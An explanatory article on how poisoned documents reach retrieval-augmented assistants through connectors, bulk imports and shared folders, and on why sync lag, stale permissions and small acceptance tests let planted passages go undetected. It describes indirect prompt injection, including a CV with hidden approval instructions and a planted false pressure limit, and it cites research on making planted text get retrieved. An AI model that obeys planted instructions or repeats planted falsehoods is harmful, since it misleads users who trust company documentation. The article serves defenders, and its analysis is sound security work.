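# Poisoned documents in connectors, bulk imports and content syncs that feed retrieval systems

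## How outside documents reach a retrieval corpus

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches relevant passages from a document store and gives them to a large language model, which uses them to write an answer. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the technique in 2020, and companies now use it for assistants that answer from their own manuals, policies, wikis and support tickets. Software fills most of the document store, or retrieval corpus, by copying files from shared drives and other systems on a schedule, often without anyone reading them first. A poisoned document is one that somebody has written or altered to corrupt the answers of a system that retrieves it. Anyone who can write to a place the software copies from can plant one, even without access to the model or the assistant.

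### From a file to an answer

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) calls the two phases of the work offline indexing and online inference.

The system indexes documents before users query it. A parser extracts the text from a PDF, a web page or a ticket, and a second step cuts that text into chunks, short passages that the system can search and retrieve. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that chunk length is a compromise, because long chunks scatter the model's attention and very short ones split up ideas. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The index stores these numbers alongside the text.

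Splitting a document into chunks matters for poisoning because it can remove information about the source. Later chunks keep the letterhead, the author's name and the word "draft" from the first page only if the software copies them as metadata.

The online phase starts when a question arrives. The system embeds the question too, and the retriever looks for the chunks whose numbers lie closest to it. A common measure is cosine similarity,

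cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u is the embedding of the question and v that of a chunk; the score approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. Top-k retrieval takes the k chunks with the highest scores, k being a small number that the operator sets. Many systems then run a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each retrieved chunk more closely and reorders them. Finally the program puts the surviving chunks and the question into one prompt, and the language model answers. Microsoft's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) and indexes* boils the online phase down to three verbs: retrieve, augment, generate.

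*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the whole system as a = G(q, R_k(q, K)), where the generator G produces the answer a from the question q and the k passages that the retriever R picks out of the corpus K. The company that deploys the assistant controls R, G and the standing instructions it gives the model. It does not control everyone who adds text to K, and the formula has no term for the author of a passage.

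### Three routes in, and who can write to each

The first route is the connector, software that reads content from another system on the assistant's behalf. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* lists more than 100 ready-made connectors for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, covering file stores such as Dropbox and Google Drive, wikis such as Confluence, and business systems such as Salesforce, ServiceNow and Jira. They come in two types. A synced connector copies content into a central index through sync jobs, which run on a schedule or in response to events and carry over whatever has been added, changed or deleted since the last run. A federated connector, which the page describes as an early preview, fetches content live when a user asks and leaves no copy in the index. Hostile text can reach the model through either type, but only a synced connector copies it into the corpus.

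Anyone who can write to a connected source can indirectly write to the retrieval corpus. For a company wiki that means employees and contractors, but for a support ticket system it includes customers, and therefore almost anyone. Microsoft's *Zendesk Ticket connector overview* describes a connector that indexes tickets created from customer inquiries, with an incremental pass every 15 minutes and a full one daily. The page lists fields such as status, requester and priority, plus "other properties", and its sample prompts include requests to summarise a ticket, which implies that the customer's own words are indexed. Attachments are not. Text from a stranger's complaint may therefore enter the company's index within 15 minutes of being filed.

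The second route is bulk import, a one-off or periodic load of many documents at once, such as a vendor's export of product manuals. The vendor's staff write the documents, along with anyone else who supplies the vendor with material. The receiving company gets finished files, may not see their edit history, and has no list of the people who could have changed them. Zhurekbay and colleagues count third-party knowledge imports, along with enterprise wikis and shared documentation, among the private sources that an attacker could use.

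The third route is shared folders that many people can edit. It overlaps with the first, since a connector reads the folder, but is treated separately because the list of people who can write to the folder grows without anyone deciding that it should. Microsoft leaves external sharing on by default across an organisation's SharePoint and OneDrive, its document-sharing services, though not every new site allows it. The company describes the feature as a way to share with partners, vendors, clients or customers. A guest whom an employee adds as a site member can add, update and delete files. Microsoft says a looser setting also allows "Anyone" links, which open files or folders to whoever has the link, without a sign-in. If such a link allows editing, a change to a document may have no name attached to it. Someone who shares a folder to settle a delivery schedule is probably not considering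 what an assistant might later read from it.

All of these writers can modify documents or web pages that a model will take in while it is running. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this ability "resource control" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attackers' other capabilities vary a great deal.

The weakest attacker is a complete outsider. In *Confundo* (2026), a paper on generating poison text, the attacker knows nothing about the target system's components, cannot query it, and can only prepare documents and rely on the system to ingest them. The attacker in *DenialRAG* is nearly as weak. This attacker can make a single insertion of at most 100 words, about what it takes to alter one paragraph of a wiki page, and cannot see the rest of the corpus.

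Customers, guests and vendors have more direct access than outsiders because the company has invited them to write. Dishonest employees or contractors, and intruders using stolen accounts, have the most direct access. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) allow for both by assuming an adversary who either submits content to the ingestion stream or controls a source that the company has already authorised. They also accept that, as a result, an item can come from the right account, with every record of its origin in order, and still be malicious.

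### Why this is a supply-chain problem

In software security, a supply chain is everything a product depends on that somebody else made. The firm that ships the product is responsible for all of it, including parts it never inspected. A retrieval corpus has the same structure. If a distributor's guest account adds a paragraph to a shared folder on Tuesday, the assistant's users can see it as company documentation by Wednesday, even though only its storage location has changed.

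The documented controls offer limited protection against planted text. Each item that a Copilot connector ingests carries an access control list, and the assistant shows users only what they may open in the source system. This protects against leaks but does little against a planted passage, which the attacker wants people to read. Ranking does not help much either. Microsoft says its search ranks external and internal results equally, based on query match, freshness and user context. "External" results come from systems outside Microsoft 365, which may include the firm's own wiki, so they are not necessarily written by outsiders. But authorship is not among the three criteria. Copilot cites its sources, and search results carry a label for the system they came from, so a careful reader can click through to the source. A label such as "Confluence" doesn't show that a guest edited the page,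 however, and the reader has to open the page history to find out.

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), RAG designers assume the threat is hostile questions from users, but deployments face hostile documents already in the knowledge base. Zhurekbay and colleagues write that standard deployments generally assume retrieved documents are trustworthy. Microsoft, however, advises developers in its RAG guide to treat retrieved content as untrusted input. This advice is sound, but it is in some tension with the purpose of RAG, which is to make the model rely on that content.

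NIST's section on supply-chain attacks covers poisoned training data and maliciously designed models from third parties, while retrieval stores come up elsewhere in the document. A security team that worked through only the supply-chain section would not be prompted to list its document feeds. These feeds are in one respect easier to attack, because poisoned training data has an effect only if a developer trains a model on it, whereas a poisoned passage is available to the assistant after the next sync job.

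### Falsehoods, instructions and honest mistakes

Poisoned content comes in two kinds. A planted falsehood is an untrue statement for the model to repeat, such as a wrong pressure limit or a warranty term that the company never offered. The model answers from the documents, as its operator intends, but the documents are wrong. A planted instruction is text meant to make the model do something, such as recommend a particular supplier or withhold a warning. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

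In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening system that reads a CV containing hidden text that orders the system to approve it. This can work because a language model enforces no boundary between the instructions and the data in its prompt. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from everything before it. He contrasts this with databases, where engineers found a way to keep a user's input from ever running as a command, and he doubts that an equally complete fix for language models will come.

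In *Securing RAG*, Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025) list planted falsehoods and planted instructions as separate risks, "knowledge corruption" and "indirect prompt injection", and note that the second becomes particularly critical when the model can call other software. Mu and colleagues make a similar distinction, but NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base as one of several indirect prompt injection techniques. Because these schemes differ, one source's figure for "prompt injection" may include planted falsehoods that another source counts separately. The distinction also matters for defence, because software that looks for commands hidden in text can look for a planted instruction but may have nothing to detect in a planted falsehood, which may differ from the truth only by a number.

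Documents can also be wrong without any malice. A superseded manual or a typing error in a price list produces a bad answer by the same path, and nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the error was deliberate. The security organisation OWASP, in its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, uses "data poisoning" for both intentional and unintentional cases. There is a practical reason for the narrower usage, which reserves "poisoned" for deliberate acts. According to Mu and colleagues, a planted text must resemble the target question closely enough to enter the top k, and must then mislead the model strongly enough to override what it already knows. A stale manual meets both conditions only by accident, whereas an attacker writes the text to meet them and may well plant a second copy after the company removes the first.

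### A manufacturer's support assistant

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer runs a support assistant over a corpus of 200,000 chunks, and its customers and technicians ask 5,000 questions a day. Every night a connector syncs a shared drive that engineers, contractors and a few distributors with guest accounts write to. Once a quarter, a component vendor sends an export of 4,000 documents, which the indexing software splits into 20,000 chunks. The latest export makes up a tenth of the corpus and contains five poisoned chunks.

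Five poisoned chunks in 20,000 make up 0.025% of the import and 0.0025% of everything the assistant can retrieve. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who contributes between 0.1% and 5% of the incoming stream, so the share here is a quarter of their minimum. Spot checks are unlikely to find so few chunks. Suppose an employee opens 100 of the 4,000 documents at random and recognises poison on sight, which is a generous assumption. The chance of finding any is about 12% if the five chunks are in five different documents, and 2.5% if they are all in one.

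The assistant will answer about 450,000 questions before the next export arrives. Most are unrelated to the five chunks and will get good answers, because a planted passage has no effect until the system retrieves it for a question.

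## What product documentation shows about sync jobs

The example of the manufacturer didn't say what its connector checks when it copies the shared drive every night. Vendors' documentation partly answers that question for five products: Microsoft 365 Copilot connectors, Google's Gemini Enterprise, Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, ChatGPT, and Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service for developers who build their own assistants. This evidence is limited because vendors write documentation to explain how a product should behave when nobody is attacking it, and they may run checks that they don't publish.

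Sync jobs follow much the same steps across products. An administrator authorises the connector and sets its scope. The connector lists the items in that scope, works out which have changed since the last run, and fetches them. The indexing software parses, chunks and embeds the text and inserts it into the index, often with a copy of each document's reading permissions. It should also remove items that are no longer in the source, but several products do this only on certain runs.

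### Authorisation and scope

A sync connector often signs in under its own account, which can read far more than any single employee can. Microsoft requires "application permissions", which belong to the software, for Azure AI Search to copy SharePoint documents together with their permissions. Delegated permissions, which would limit the software to what one signed-in user can open, do not work for this. The administrator can grant access to every site or approve sites one at a time. Engineers at Microsoft (2026) say that giving an application read access to all sites is a common mistake.

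Some connectors have a broad scope by default. According to Microsoft, Copilot's Salesforce connector indexes all objects with no filter unless an administrator changes the settings. Until October 2026, ChatGPT could copy a company's Google Drive. In the version that administrators managed, according to OpenAI's *Google Drive app with sync*, a service account read the Drive on everyone's behalf and covered all shared drives by default. Gemini Enterprise lets companies narrow the scope. Google Cloud's *Connect Microsoft SharePoint Online with data ingestion* explains how to limit the connector to one site or to selected content within it. For Jira, a ticket system, Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* describes separate stores for issues, attachments, comments and work logs. In principle, a company could keep its assistant from using the comments, which are probably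 the part of Jira where the most people can write.

Vendors mostly discuss broad access as a confidentiality problem, but it also increases the risk of poisoning, because each additional site adds people who can write content that the connector indexes. For example, a connector with company-wide access might read a folder every night where a distributor keeps delivery notes. A service technician has no reason to open that folder, but if the technician's account has permission for it, the assistant can use its contents to answer the technician's questions.

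The decision to connect a source may not get much attention either. Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)* describes synced connectors that employees can set up themselves. Administrators have seven days to hide or disable each new connector before Microsoft enables it by default.

### Finding what has changed

Re-reading a whole source is slow, so most products combine full and incremental crawls. Microsoft defines a full crawl for Copilot connectors as one that reads the entire source and updates every item in the index. An incremental crawl updates only the items that have changed since the last crawl. To find them, the software may compare timestamps, as Azure AI Search does for files in Azure Storage, or request a list of changes from the source.

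In a third method, the source sends an event notice for each change as it happens. AWS News' *Build and deploy an automatic sync solution for Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* (2026) summarises a design of this type from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A change in a storage folder triggers a request for a sync job. Bedrock allows only five concurrent jobs per account and one per knowledge base, so requests wait in a queue, and the knowledge base can fall behind its source even with event notices.

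The resulting delays vary from minutes to weeks. The Salesforce connector runs an incremental crawl every 15 minutes by default. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025), OpenAI told customers that changes in SharePoint would reach ChatGPT's synced copy within an hour. Users of Bedrock's managed version had to start each sync by hand or build their own scheduler until September, when AWS added daily, weekly and monthly schedules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (2026) suggests daily syncs for a busy support wiki, weekly for policy documents and monthly for reference material. Matching the schedule to how often the content changes is sensible for freshness, but the schedule also determines how long a bad document stays in the synced copy after somebody deletes it from the source.

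Change detection identifies edited documents but does not check whether anyone approved the edits. According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, Bedrock skips unchanged documents, ingests new ones, reprocesses those whose content or metadata has changed, and removes those no longer in the source. None of these steps sends a changed document back to the person who approved the earlier version. If an engineer at the manufacturer checks an installation guide on Monday and a guest alters one torque value on Tuesday, the next sync replaces the checked text with the altered text, under the same title and in the same place.

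Skipping unchanged documents can leave old ones unscanned. If the company adds a scanner to its indexing software in June, the scanner won't necessarily check a document last edited in March unless someone runs the indexing again on older documents.

### From parsing to insertion

Parsing and chunking may break up a planted passage or leave it whole. For this stage, AWS tells customers to check that they have configured the connection and the embedding model, that the files are in supported formats and under the size limit, and that any metadata files have the right names and settings. AWS's *Sync a data source*, which covers the managed version, has almost the same list. Neither list includes a check on who wrote the text, whether it is true or whether it contains instructions to a model.

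Microsoft's listed defaults for the Salesforce connector similarly cover read permissions, user identity matching, the choice of objects, filters and crawl frequency. Google Cloud lets an administrator attach a "sensitive data protection policy" to a Gemini Enterprise data store, but that type of policy is meant for confidential information, which a planted falsehood about a pressure limit does not contain.

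When a Bedrock job finishes, the administrator sees a green success banner, and the job's statistics show whether the software ingested each document. A poisoned document in a supported format counts as a success. The new chunks can take a few more minutes to become available to queries, depending on the database.

Bedrock also lets customers add custom code that transforms documents during ingestion, so a company could put its own check there. A Bedrock metadata file shares the name of the document it describes, and if only the metadata changes, Bedrock can usually update it without processing the document again. A company might use this file to mark a document "approved", but the label offers little protection if the people who can edit the document can also edit its metadata file.

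### Permissions as of the last sync

Connectors copy access control lists along with the documents, and these copies can go out of date. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* uses the term "stale permissions window" for the time between a change at the source and the sync that picks it up.

According to Microsoft's FAQ, a full crawl by its Copilot connectors updates permissions but an incremental crawl does not, so indexed permissions can be out of date between full crawls. Practical 365's *Extending SharePoint Enterprise Search with Microsoft Graph Connectors* advises administrators to trigger a full re-index after a permission change and notes that the update can take up to a day to appear. M365 Admin's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) reproduces a Microsoft roadmap entry for a partial remedy, more frequent permission updates, listed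 for release in June 2026. The entry does not confirm that every connector now has them.

When an administrator changes the permissions of a SharePoint file that has its own settings, Azure AI Search picks up the change on its next run. An ordinary run misses changes that files inherit from a folder or site, so the index keeps using the old permissions until somebody orders a resync. The permissions also have to be on every chunk, because the filter works on chunks rather than on the source document.

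Permission checks are optional for SharePoint in Bedrock. With the option on, Bedrock filters results using the permissions from its last crawl, and for SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence it also checks with the source in real time, according to AWS. But AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes the feature as "not a security boundary", because the customer's own application must identify the user. With the option off, the source returns everything to everyone, even if other sources in the same knowledge base apply permissions, according to *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* on the personal blog Barking Iguana.

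Stale permissions can also hamper the response to a poisoning incident. If the manufacturer finds a suspicious file, it might close the whole folder to staff while it investigates. With an Azure index, the ordinary run misses inherited changes like this one, so the assistant may keep quoting the file to staff who have just lost access. Removing a guest's right to edit does even less, because it doesn't affect text the connector has already copied.

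### Deletions that arrive late or never

According to Microsoft's FAQ, incremental crawls for Copilot connectors do not handle deletions, so a deleted item stays in the index until the next full crawl. On the Salesforce connector's default schedule, new text can enter the index within 15 minutes, but removing it may take a whole day. If somebody adds a file and deletes it half an hour later, the assistant can keep using it for the rest of the day, even though a colleague who checks the source system will not find it.

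Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent on this point. For a preview feature that displays connector data on topic cards, Microsoft says its systems should process deletions within 30 days, and it encourages administrators to schedule either an incremental or a full crawl at intervals of under 14 days. If the FAQ is right, the incremental option would not help, and administrators would do better to rely on full crawls.

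Connectors that customers or partners build are even harder to vouch for. Microsoft says it cannot see changes in their sources until the connector reports them. Developers have had to write separate code to handle deletions, and Microsoft's *Full refresh of custom connectors datasource* (2025) lists a function in development that would remove that need.

Azure AI Search handles deletions differently depending on the source. Its SharePoint indexer detects them automatically on the next run, according to Microsoft's *Index data from SharePoint document libraries*. Its indexers for Azure Storage do not track deletions, and Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* warns of "orphan" documents that remain in the index after the originals are gone. It suggests a "soft delete", where the customer marks a file as deleted before removing it so that the indexer can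 detect the change.

In Gemini Enterprise, too, incremental syncs by custom connectors handle only additions and updates, while full syncs also handle deletions, according to Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Refresh structured and unstructured data* explains that when a customer refreshes data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, the default mode adds new documents and replaces existing ones that have the same identifier. The customer has to request a full rebuild. The one-time import described in Google Cloud's *Import from BigQuery* stays unchanged until somebody refreshes it manually. Periodic imports run every one, three or five days, and the customer can't force one in between. A vendor that withdraws a faulty manual from its next export therefore can't assume that its customers' assistants have stopped quoting it.

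Bedrock has the simplest rule of the group, since every sync removes documents that are no longer in the source. A deleted file can remain available until the next sync. At the manufacturer's 5,000 questions a day, that could mean up to 35,000 questions on a weekly schedule and about 150,000 on a monthly one, though most of them would be unrelated to the file. An administrator who knows about the problem can start a sync immediately.

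Disconnecting a source does not always remove its content. AWS lets customers keep the embeddings when they delete a data source or knowledge base, and the underlying vector store remains in either case. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that users who disconnected their own Google Drive account did not remove an index that their administrator managed.

| Product | New and changed content | Deletions at the source | Changes to reading permissions |
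|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot synced connectors | Incremental and full crawls; every 15 minutes and daily by default for Salesforce | Full crawl only | Full crawl; roadmap listed faster updates for June 2026 |
| Azure AI Search indexers | Each run | Next run for SharePoint; not detected by default for Azure Storage | SharePoint: next run for a file's own permissions, resync for inherited ones |
| Gemini Enterprise, ingestion | Depends on the source; BigQuery once, or every 1, 3 or 5 days | Full sync for custom connectors; full rebuild for BigQuery refreshes | SharePoint: as of the last sync, according to Microsoft |
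| Amazon Bedrock | Manual or scheduled syncs | Next sync | Optional for SharePoint; last crawl plus a real-time check |
| ChatGPT, live apps | Read at question time | No synced copy to remove | Checked at question time |

These delays are intended, and a company can measure its own with a harmless test. An administrator adds a file containing an invented product name, waits until the assistant can answer a question about it, then deletes the file and keeps asking to see how long the assistant can still answer.

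### Copying against fetching live

Federated connectors remove most of this lag because they read from the source live and keep no indexed copy that could go out of date. Once somebody deletes a poisoned file, the next query can't retrieve it from the source, and permission changes apply just as quickly. Microsoft notes that federated Copilot connectors also don't require administrator access to the source, unlike synced ones.

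ChatGPT has moved entirely from sync to live apps. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced that administrator-managed sync was being retired and directed customers to live apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams. Sync that individual users authorised has also ended. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, the live Drive app cannot use files that the connected account cannot open.

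The live app can still read a planted passage in any file that others have shared with the employee, and it may do so sooner than a synced connector would, because an edit takes effect at the next question. A scheduled sync leaves some hours in which a company could inspect new material before the assistant uses it, and quarantine designs depend on such a delay. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* states that its layered safeguards reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not eliminate it.

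Administrators can limit what the live apps reach, but for Google Drive they can only allow or block whole shared drives, not single folders or files. OpenAI also warns them not to rely on their old sync settings to determine what the live apps can access. An administrator who once excluded a drive that outside contractors edit should therefore check that the exclusion still applies.

Live access has practical drawbacks, which may explain why other vendors still offer both live access and indexing. *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's developer forum, describes live queries as slower and their results as "siloed", whereas an index returns results quickly and combines several sources. However, Microsoft recommends its live option for custom assistants that use SharePoint over the Azure indexer, whose support for document permissions is still limited.

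### Microsoft's comparison of 18 May 2026

Microsoft has compared how its own Copilot and three competitors, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude Enterprise, read SharePoint files. The testers asked each assistant to summarise a named file from a link, and varied the file's permissions, sensitivity labels and encryption.

None of the four assistants could read a file that the user had no right to open, but they differed in how they handled Microsoft's additional controls. When the testers applied a policy against processing a labelled file, Copilot complied with it and the other three read the file. In another test, the user was outside the groups allowed on a restricted site, and Claude still gave a high-level summary based on search metadata. But only Copilot could decrypt an encrypted file for a user with the right to read it.

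The paper contains much less evidence about sync connectors than its warnings might suggest. According to a footnote, access through the ChatGPT and Gemini sync connectors reflects SharePoint's permissions as of the last sync. That matches how copied permissions generally work, but Microsoft does not report changing a permission and measuring how long each product took to reflect the change. OpenAI has since retired those ChatGPT connectors. The testers also planted no false or hostile text, so the results concern which files an assistant may read and have no direct bearing on whether it should believe them.

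Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Takes Aim at ChatGPT*, it "would very much like" its customers to choose Copilot over ChatGPT, and it runs a marketing page on why Copilot beats Claude Enterprise for work. The test design favoured Copilot in at least one respect. The testers had configured the policy to block processing by Copilot, so it is not very surprising that Copilot obeyed it and the three rivals did not. A customer might still want every assistant to respect such a policy, and the result is useful to anyone who assumed they all would.

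The paper recommends that other vendors fetch content live instead of copying it in bulk, check permissions at the time of each question, and quickly purge copies when a user loses access. This is good advice for limiting stale copies, and it applies equally to Microsoft. In the same paper, Microsoft credits Copilot with enforcing permission changes immediately. That may be true of files that stay within Microsoft 365, but for pages that a synced connector copies from Confluence or records it copies from Salesforce, Microsoft's own FAQ describes the same type of delay that the paper criticises in its competitors.

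## Why a planted passage waits for a particular question

A planted passage can affect an answer only if the question brings it into the top k results, so it can sit in the index for months without effect. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) calls this requirement the "retrieval condition".

### The retrieval condition

Let s(q, p) be the similarity between a question q and a planted chunk p, and let c_k(q) be the k-th highest score among all the other chunks. The system retrieves p only if

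s(q, p) > c_k(q).

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) give a similar inequality in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. Their printed formula for general k puts the cutoff one rank too low, but their version for k = 1 correctly requires the planted text to score higher than everything else in the corpus.

Suppose the manufacturer's assistant retrieves five chunks per question, and a planted chunk gives a pump's maximum pressure as 16 bar when the true limit is 10. A technician asks for the maximum pressure. The five best competing chunks score 0.83, 0.79, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.71, so the cutoff is 0.71. The planted chunk scores 0.74, so it takes fourth place and replaces the chunk at 0.71. Another technician asks what pressure to use for a leak test after changing a seal. The false limit would be just as misleading here, but the planted chunk scores 0.68 against a cutoff of 0.72, so the system leaves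 it out.

The score a planted chunk needs to be retrieved depends on the scores of competing chunks. If the company had written little about leak tests and the fifth-best competitor scored 0.60, a planted chunk scoring 0.68 would rank in the top five. An attacker therefore needs a less exact match on subjects that the company has documented poorly.

Chang and colleagues found that planted text written without regard to retrieval was never retrieved for natural questions on 11 standard search collections. When they tuned the text to the question, retrieval rose to nearly 100%. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents per question that contained the question's wording. These made up 0.10% and 0.14% of two collections, yet a pretrained embedding model put at least one of them in the top ten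 for every question.

Chang and colleagues report only modest gains from repeating the question, which seems to conflict with this. Scale may explain part of the difference. Chang and colleagues planted one text in collections of up to 8.8 million documents, whereas Sung and colleagues planted five in collections of 5,183 and 3,633. A larger collection usually has more close competitors, which raise the cutoff.

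### The set of triggering questions

The triggering questions for a planted chunk are all those that meet the retrieval condition:

T(p) = { q : s(q, p) > c_k(q) }.

This reverses an ordinary search, which starts from a question and finds documents. Database researchers have studied such reverse queries for years. *Inverse Queries For Multidimensional Spaces* (2011) gives the example of finding the customer searches that return a given product. A reverse query over two separate sets, such as questions and chunks, is called a bichromatic reverse k-nearest-neighbour query, which *Maximizing the Influence of Bichromatic Reverse k Nearest Neighbors in Geo-Social Networks* (2022) defines in general terms. A company could run this query on its log of past questions, but not on questions that nobody has asked yet.

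Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, offer a formal definition of RAG poisoning. They count an attack as successful for a trigger query q* if

R(q*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅,

where D_poi is the set of poisoned documents, D′ is the knowledge base after the attacker has added them, and R returns the retrieved documents. For a single planted chunk and a top-k retriever, T(p) is the set of all questions q* that satisfy this definition. It includes cases where the model reads the planted passage and ignores it.

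The same paper defines "trigger-based" poisoning by whether a question contains words the attacker chose. That definition fits the manufacturer's case less well, because the leak-test question contains the word "pressure" and still does not retrieve the planted chunk, while a question without that word might.

An attacker doesn't have to guess a question exactly. Sung and colleagues also tested 162 longer questions, using planted documents that shared only a few of each question's words. A planted document sharing two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of the significant ones, reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions, rising to 89.5% with four words.

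Covering several questions with one document is harder. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a document aimed at two related questions reached the top ten results 76.3% of the time, compared with 58.4% for one aimed at five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a simple attack that leaves the answer correct when a question is related to the target but does not paraphrase it. However, *UniC-RAG* (2025) presents a method for making one text work for a group of questions, so the set of triggering questions is not always small.

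### From a question to a wrong answer

Retrieval is one step in a chain. For any one question that reaches the assistant, the probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(asked) × P(retrieved | asked) × P(passes reranker | retrieved) × P(model acts | passes),

where "asked" means that the question is one the attacker aimed at, and each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often edited text gets through each stage after a user asks a question. They edited Amazon product listings using seven attack methods, rebuilt the index and ran the full system. With an embedding-based retriever, on average 82.8% of the edited listings were retrieved in the top ten, 31.3% were among the five that the reranker passed on, and 24.0% appeared in the final recommendations. Dividing each figure by the one before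 shows that the reranker passed on 38% of the retrieved listings and the model recommended 77% of those.

The averages combine methods with widely different results, from 59% for the best to 1% for the weakest. Each listing had ranked tenth before the edit, so the 82.8% measures how often a listing stayed in the top ten. A new document would first have to reach the top ten. The experiment used one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and generator. *Rag and Roll* (2024), an earlier end-to-end evaluation, found that the better attacks settled at a success rate of around 40%.

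The researchers measured these success rates using questions they chose themselves. In a deployed assistant, a given user asking the question that the planted passage targets may be by far the least likely step in the attack.

### The average wait and the missed test

Suppose 1 question in 10,000 triggers the planted chunk, so p = 0.0001. If questions arrive independently and the mix of subjects stays the same, the average wait for the first trigger is 1/p, or 10,000 questions, which takes two days at 5,000 questions a day. The chance of no trigger is 61% for the first day and 3% for the first week. Over the 90 days before the next vendor export, the assistant would retrieve the chunk about 45 times.

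Not every retrieval leads to a wrong answer. At the average reranking and generation rates that Yin and colleagues measured in product search, the mean wait for a harmful answer would be about a week, though those rates may not apply to a support assistant. Real questions also come in clusters, so a passage about the annual plant shutdown might go unretrieved for eleven months and then mislead several technicians in the same week.

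Now suppose the manufacturer runs an acceptance test after each import, with 200 questions drawn from the same traffic. The probability that none of them triggers the chunk is

(1 − p)^n = 0.9999^200 ≈ 0.98.

The test misses the chunk 98% of the time. The company would need about 30,000 questions, or six days of traffic, for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and somebody would still have to notice that the answer was wrong. The import in the running example contains five poisoned chunks. If each were triggered by a different 1 in 10,000 questions, the test would still miss all five about 90% of the time.

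If all 200 answers are correct, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of questions get a wrong answer. At its volume of traffic, that could still mean up to 75 wrong answers a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the general problem: evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions. They give the probability of at least one failure in n queries as

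1 − ∏(1 − p_i),

where p_i is the chance that query i produces the bad behaviour. If every p_i equals p, this is the complement of the formula above. They likewise assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), even tests that simulate deployment have limited statistical resolution for infrequent behaviours.

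Jones and colleagues propose forecasting rare failures from small tests by measuring the small chance of failure on each test query and extrapolating from the largest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. This method probably wouldn't help against a planted passage. If none of the test questions trigger retrieval of the passage, its chance of entering the prompt is zero for every question, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

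Average accuracy is no better as a warning sign. If the assistant normally answers 90% of questions correctly and every triggering question turns a correct answer into a wrong one, accuracy falls to 89.99%, which is one extra error every two days on top of 500 ordinary errors a day. On a 200-question test, chance moves the score by about two percentage points, about 200 times the effect of the planted chunk.

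Checking whether the assistant found the right document can be misleading too. When Sung and colleagues planted five documents per question, a search that combined keywords and meaning still returned a relevant document alongside the poison for about 55% of questions. A test that looked only for the relevant document would have passed all of these. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned agent memory, therefore also reports the share of retrieved text that is poisoned and how often a poisoned item ranks first, two measures that accuracy combines. Both require knowing which items are poisoned, so they suit experiments with planted text better than routine monitoring.

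### When the corpus or the asker changes

The calculations above hold the corpus and the asker's permissions fixed. Arzanipour and colleagues' definition of poisoning also has no term for later deletions or for who is asking. But the cutoff depends on the competing chunks, so deletions or a different asker's permissions can change it even when the planted chunk stays the same.

The table applies the retrieval condition to the leak-test question. The results are deductions and have not been tested by experiment. They assume that the search finds the true top five, that nobody alters the planted chunk or the embedding model, and that the system removes chunks the asker isn't allowed to read before it ranks the rest.

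| Situation | Five best competing scores | Cutoff | Planted chunk | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with full access | 0.81, 0.78, 0.75, 0.73, 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | No |
| Same engineer, after the company archives the service manual | 0.81, 0.75, 0.73, 0.72, 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Outside technician who cannot open the internal test procedures | 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.64, 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 | Yes |

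The service manual supplied the chunk that scored 0.78. Once the company archives the manual and the connector removes it from the index, the sixth-best competitor moves up to fifth and the cutoff drops below the planted chunk's score. If an attacker planted the chunk in January and the company archives the manual in June, the leak-test question becomes dangerous in June, although no new document has arrived. In January, this wording of the question would not have retrieved the planted chunk, no matter how many times it was asked. If the company adds a new edition of the manual that matches the question equally well, the cutoff rises again and the planted chunk is no longer retrieved, but it stays in the index.

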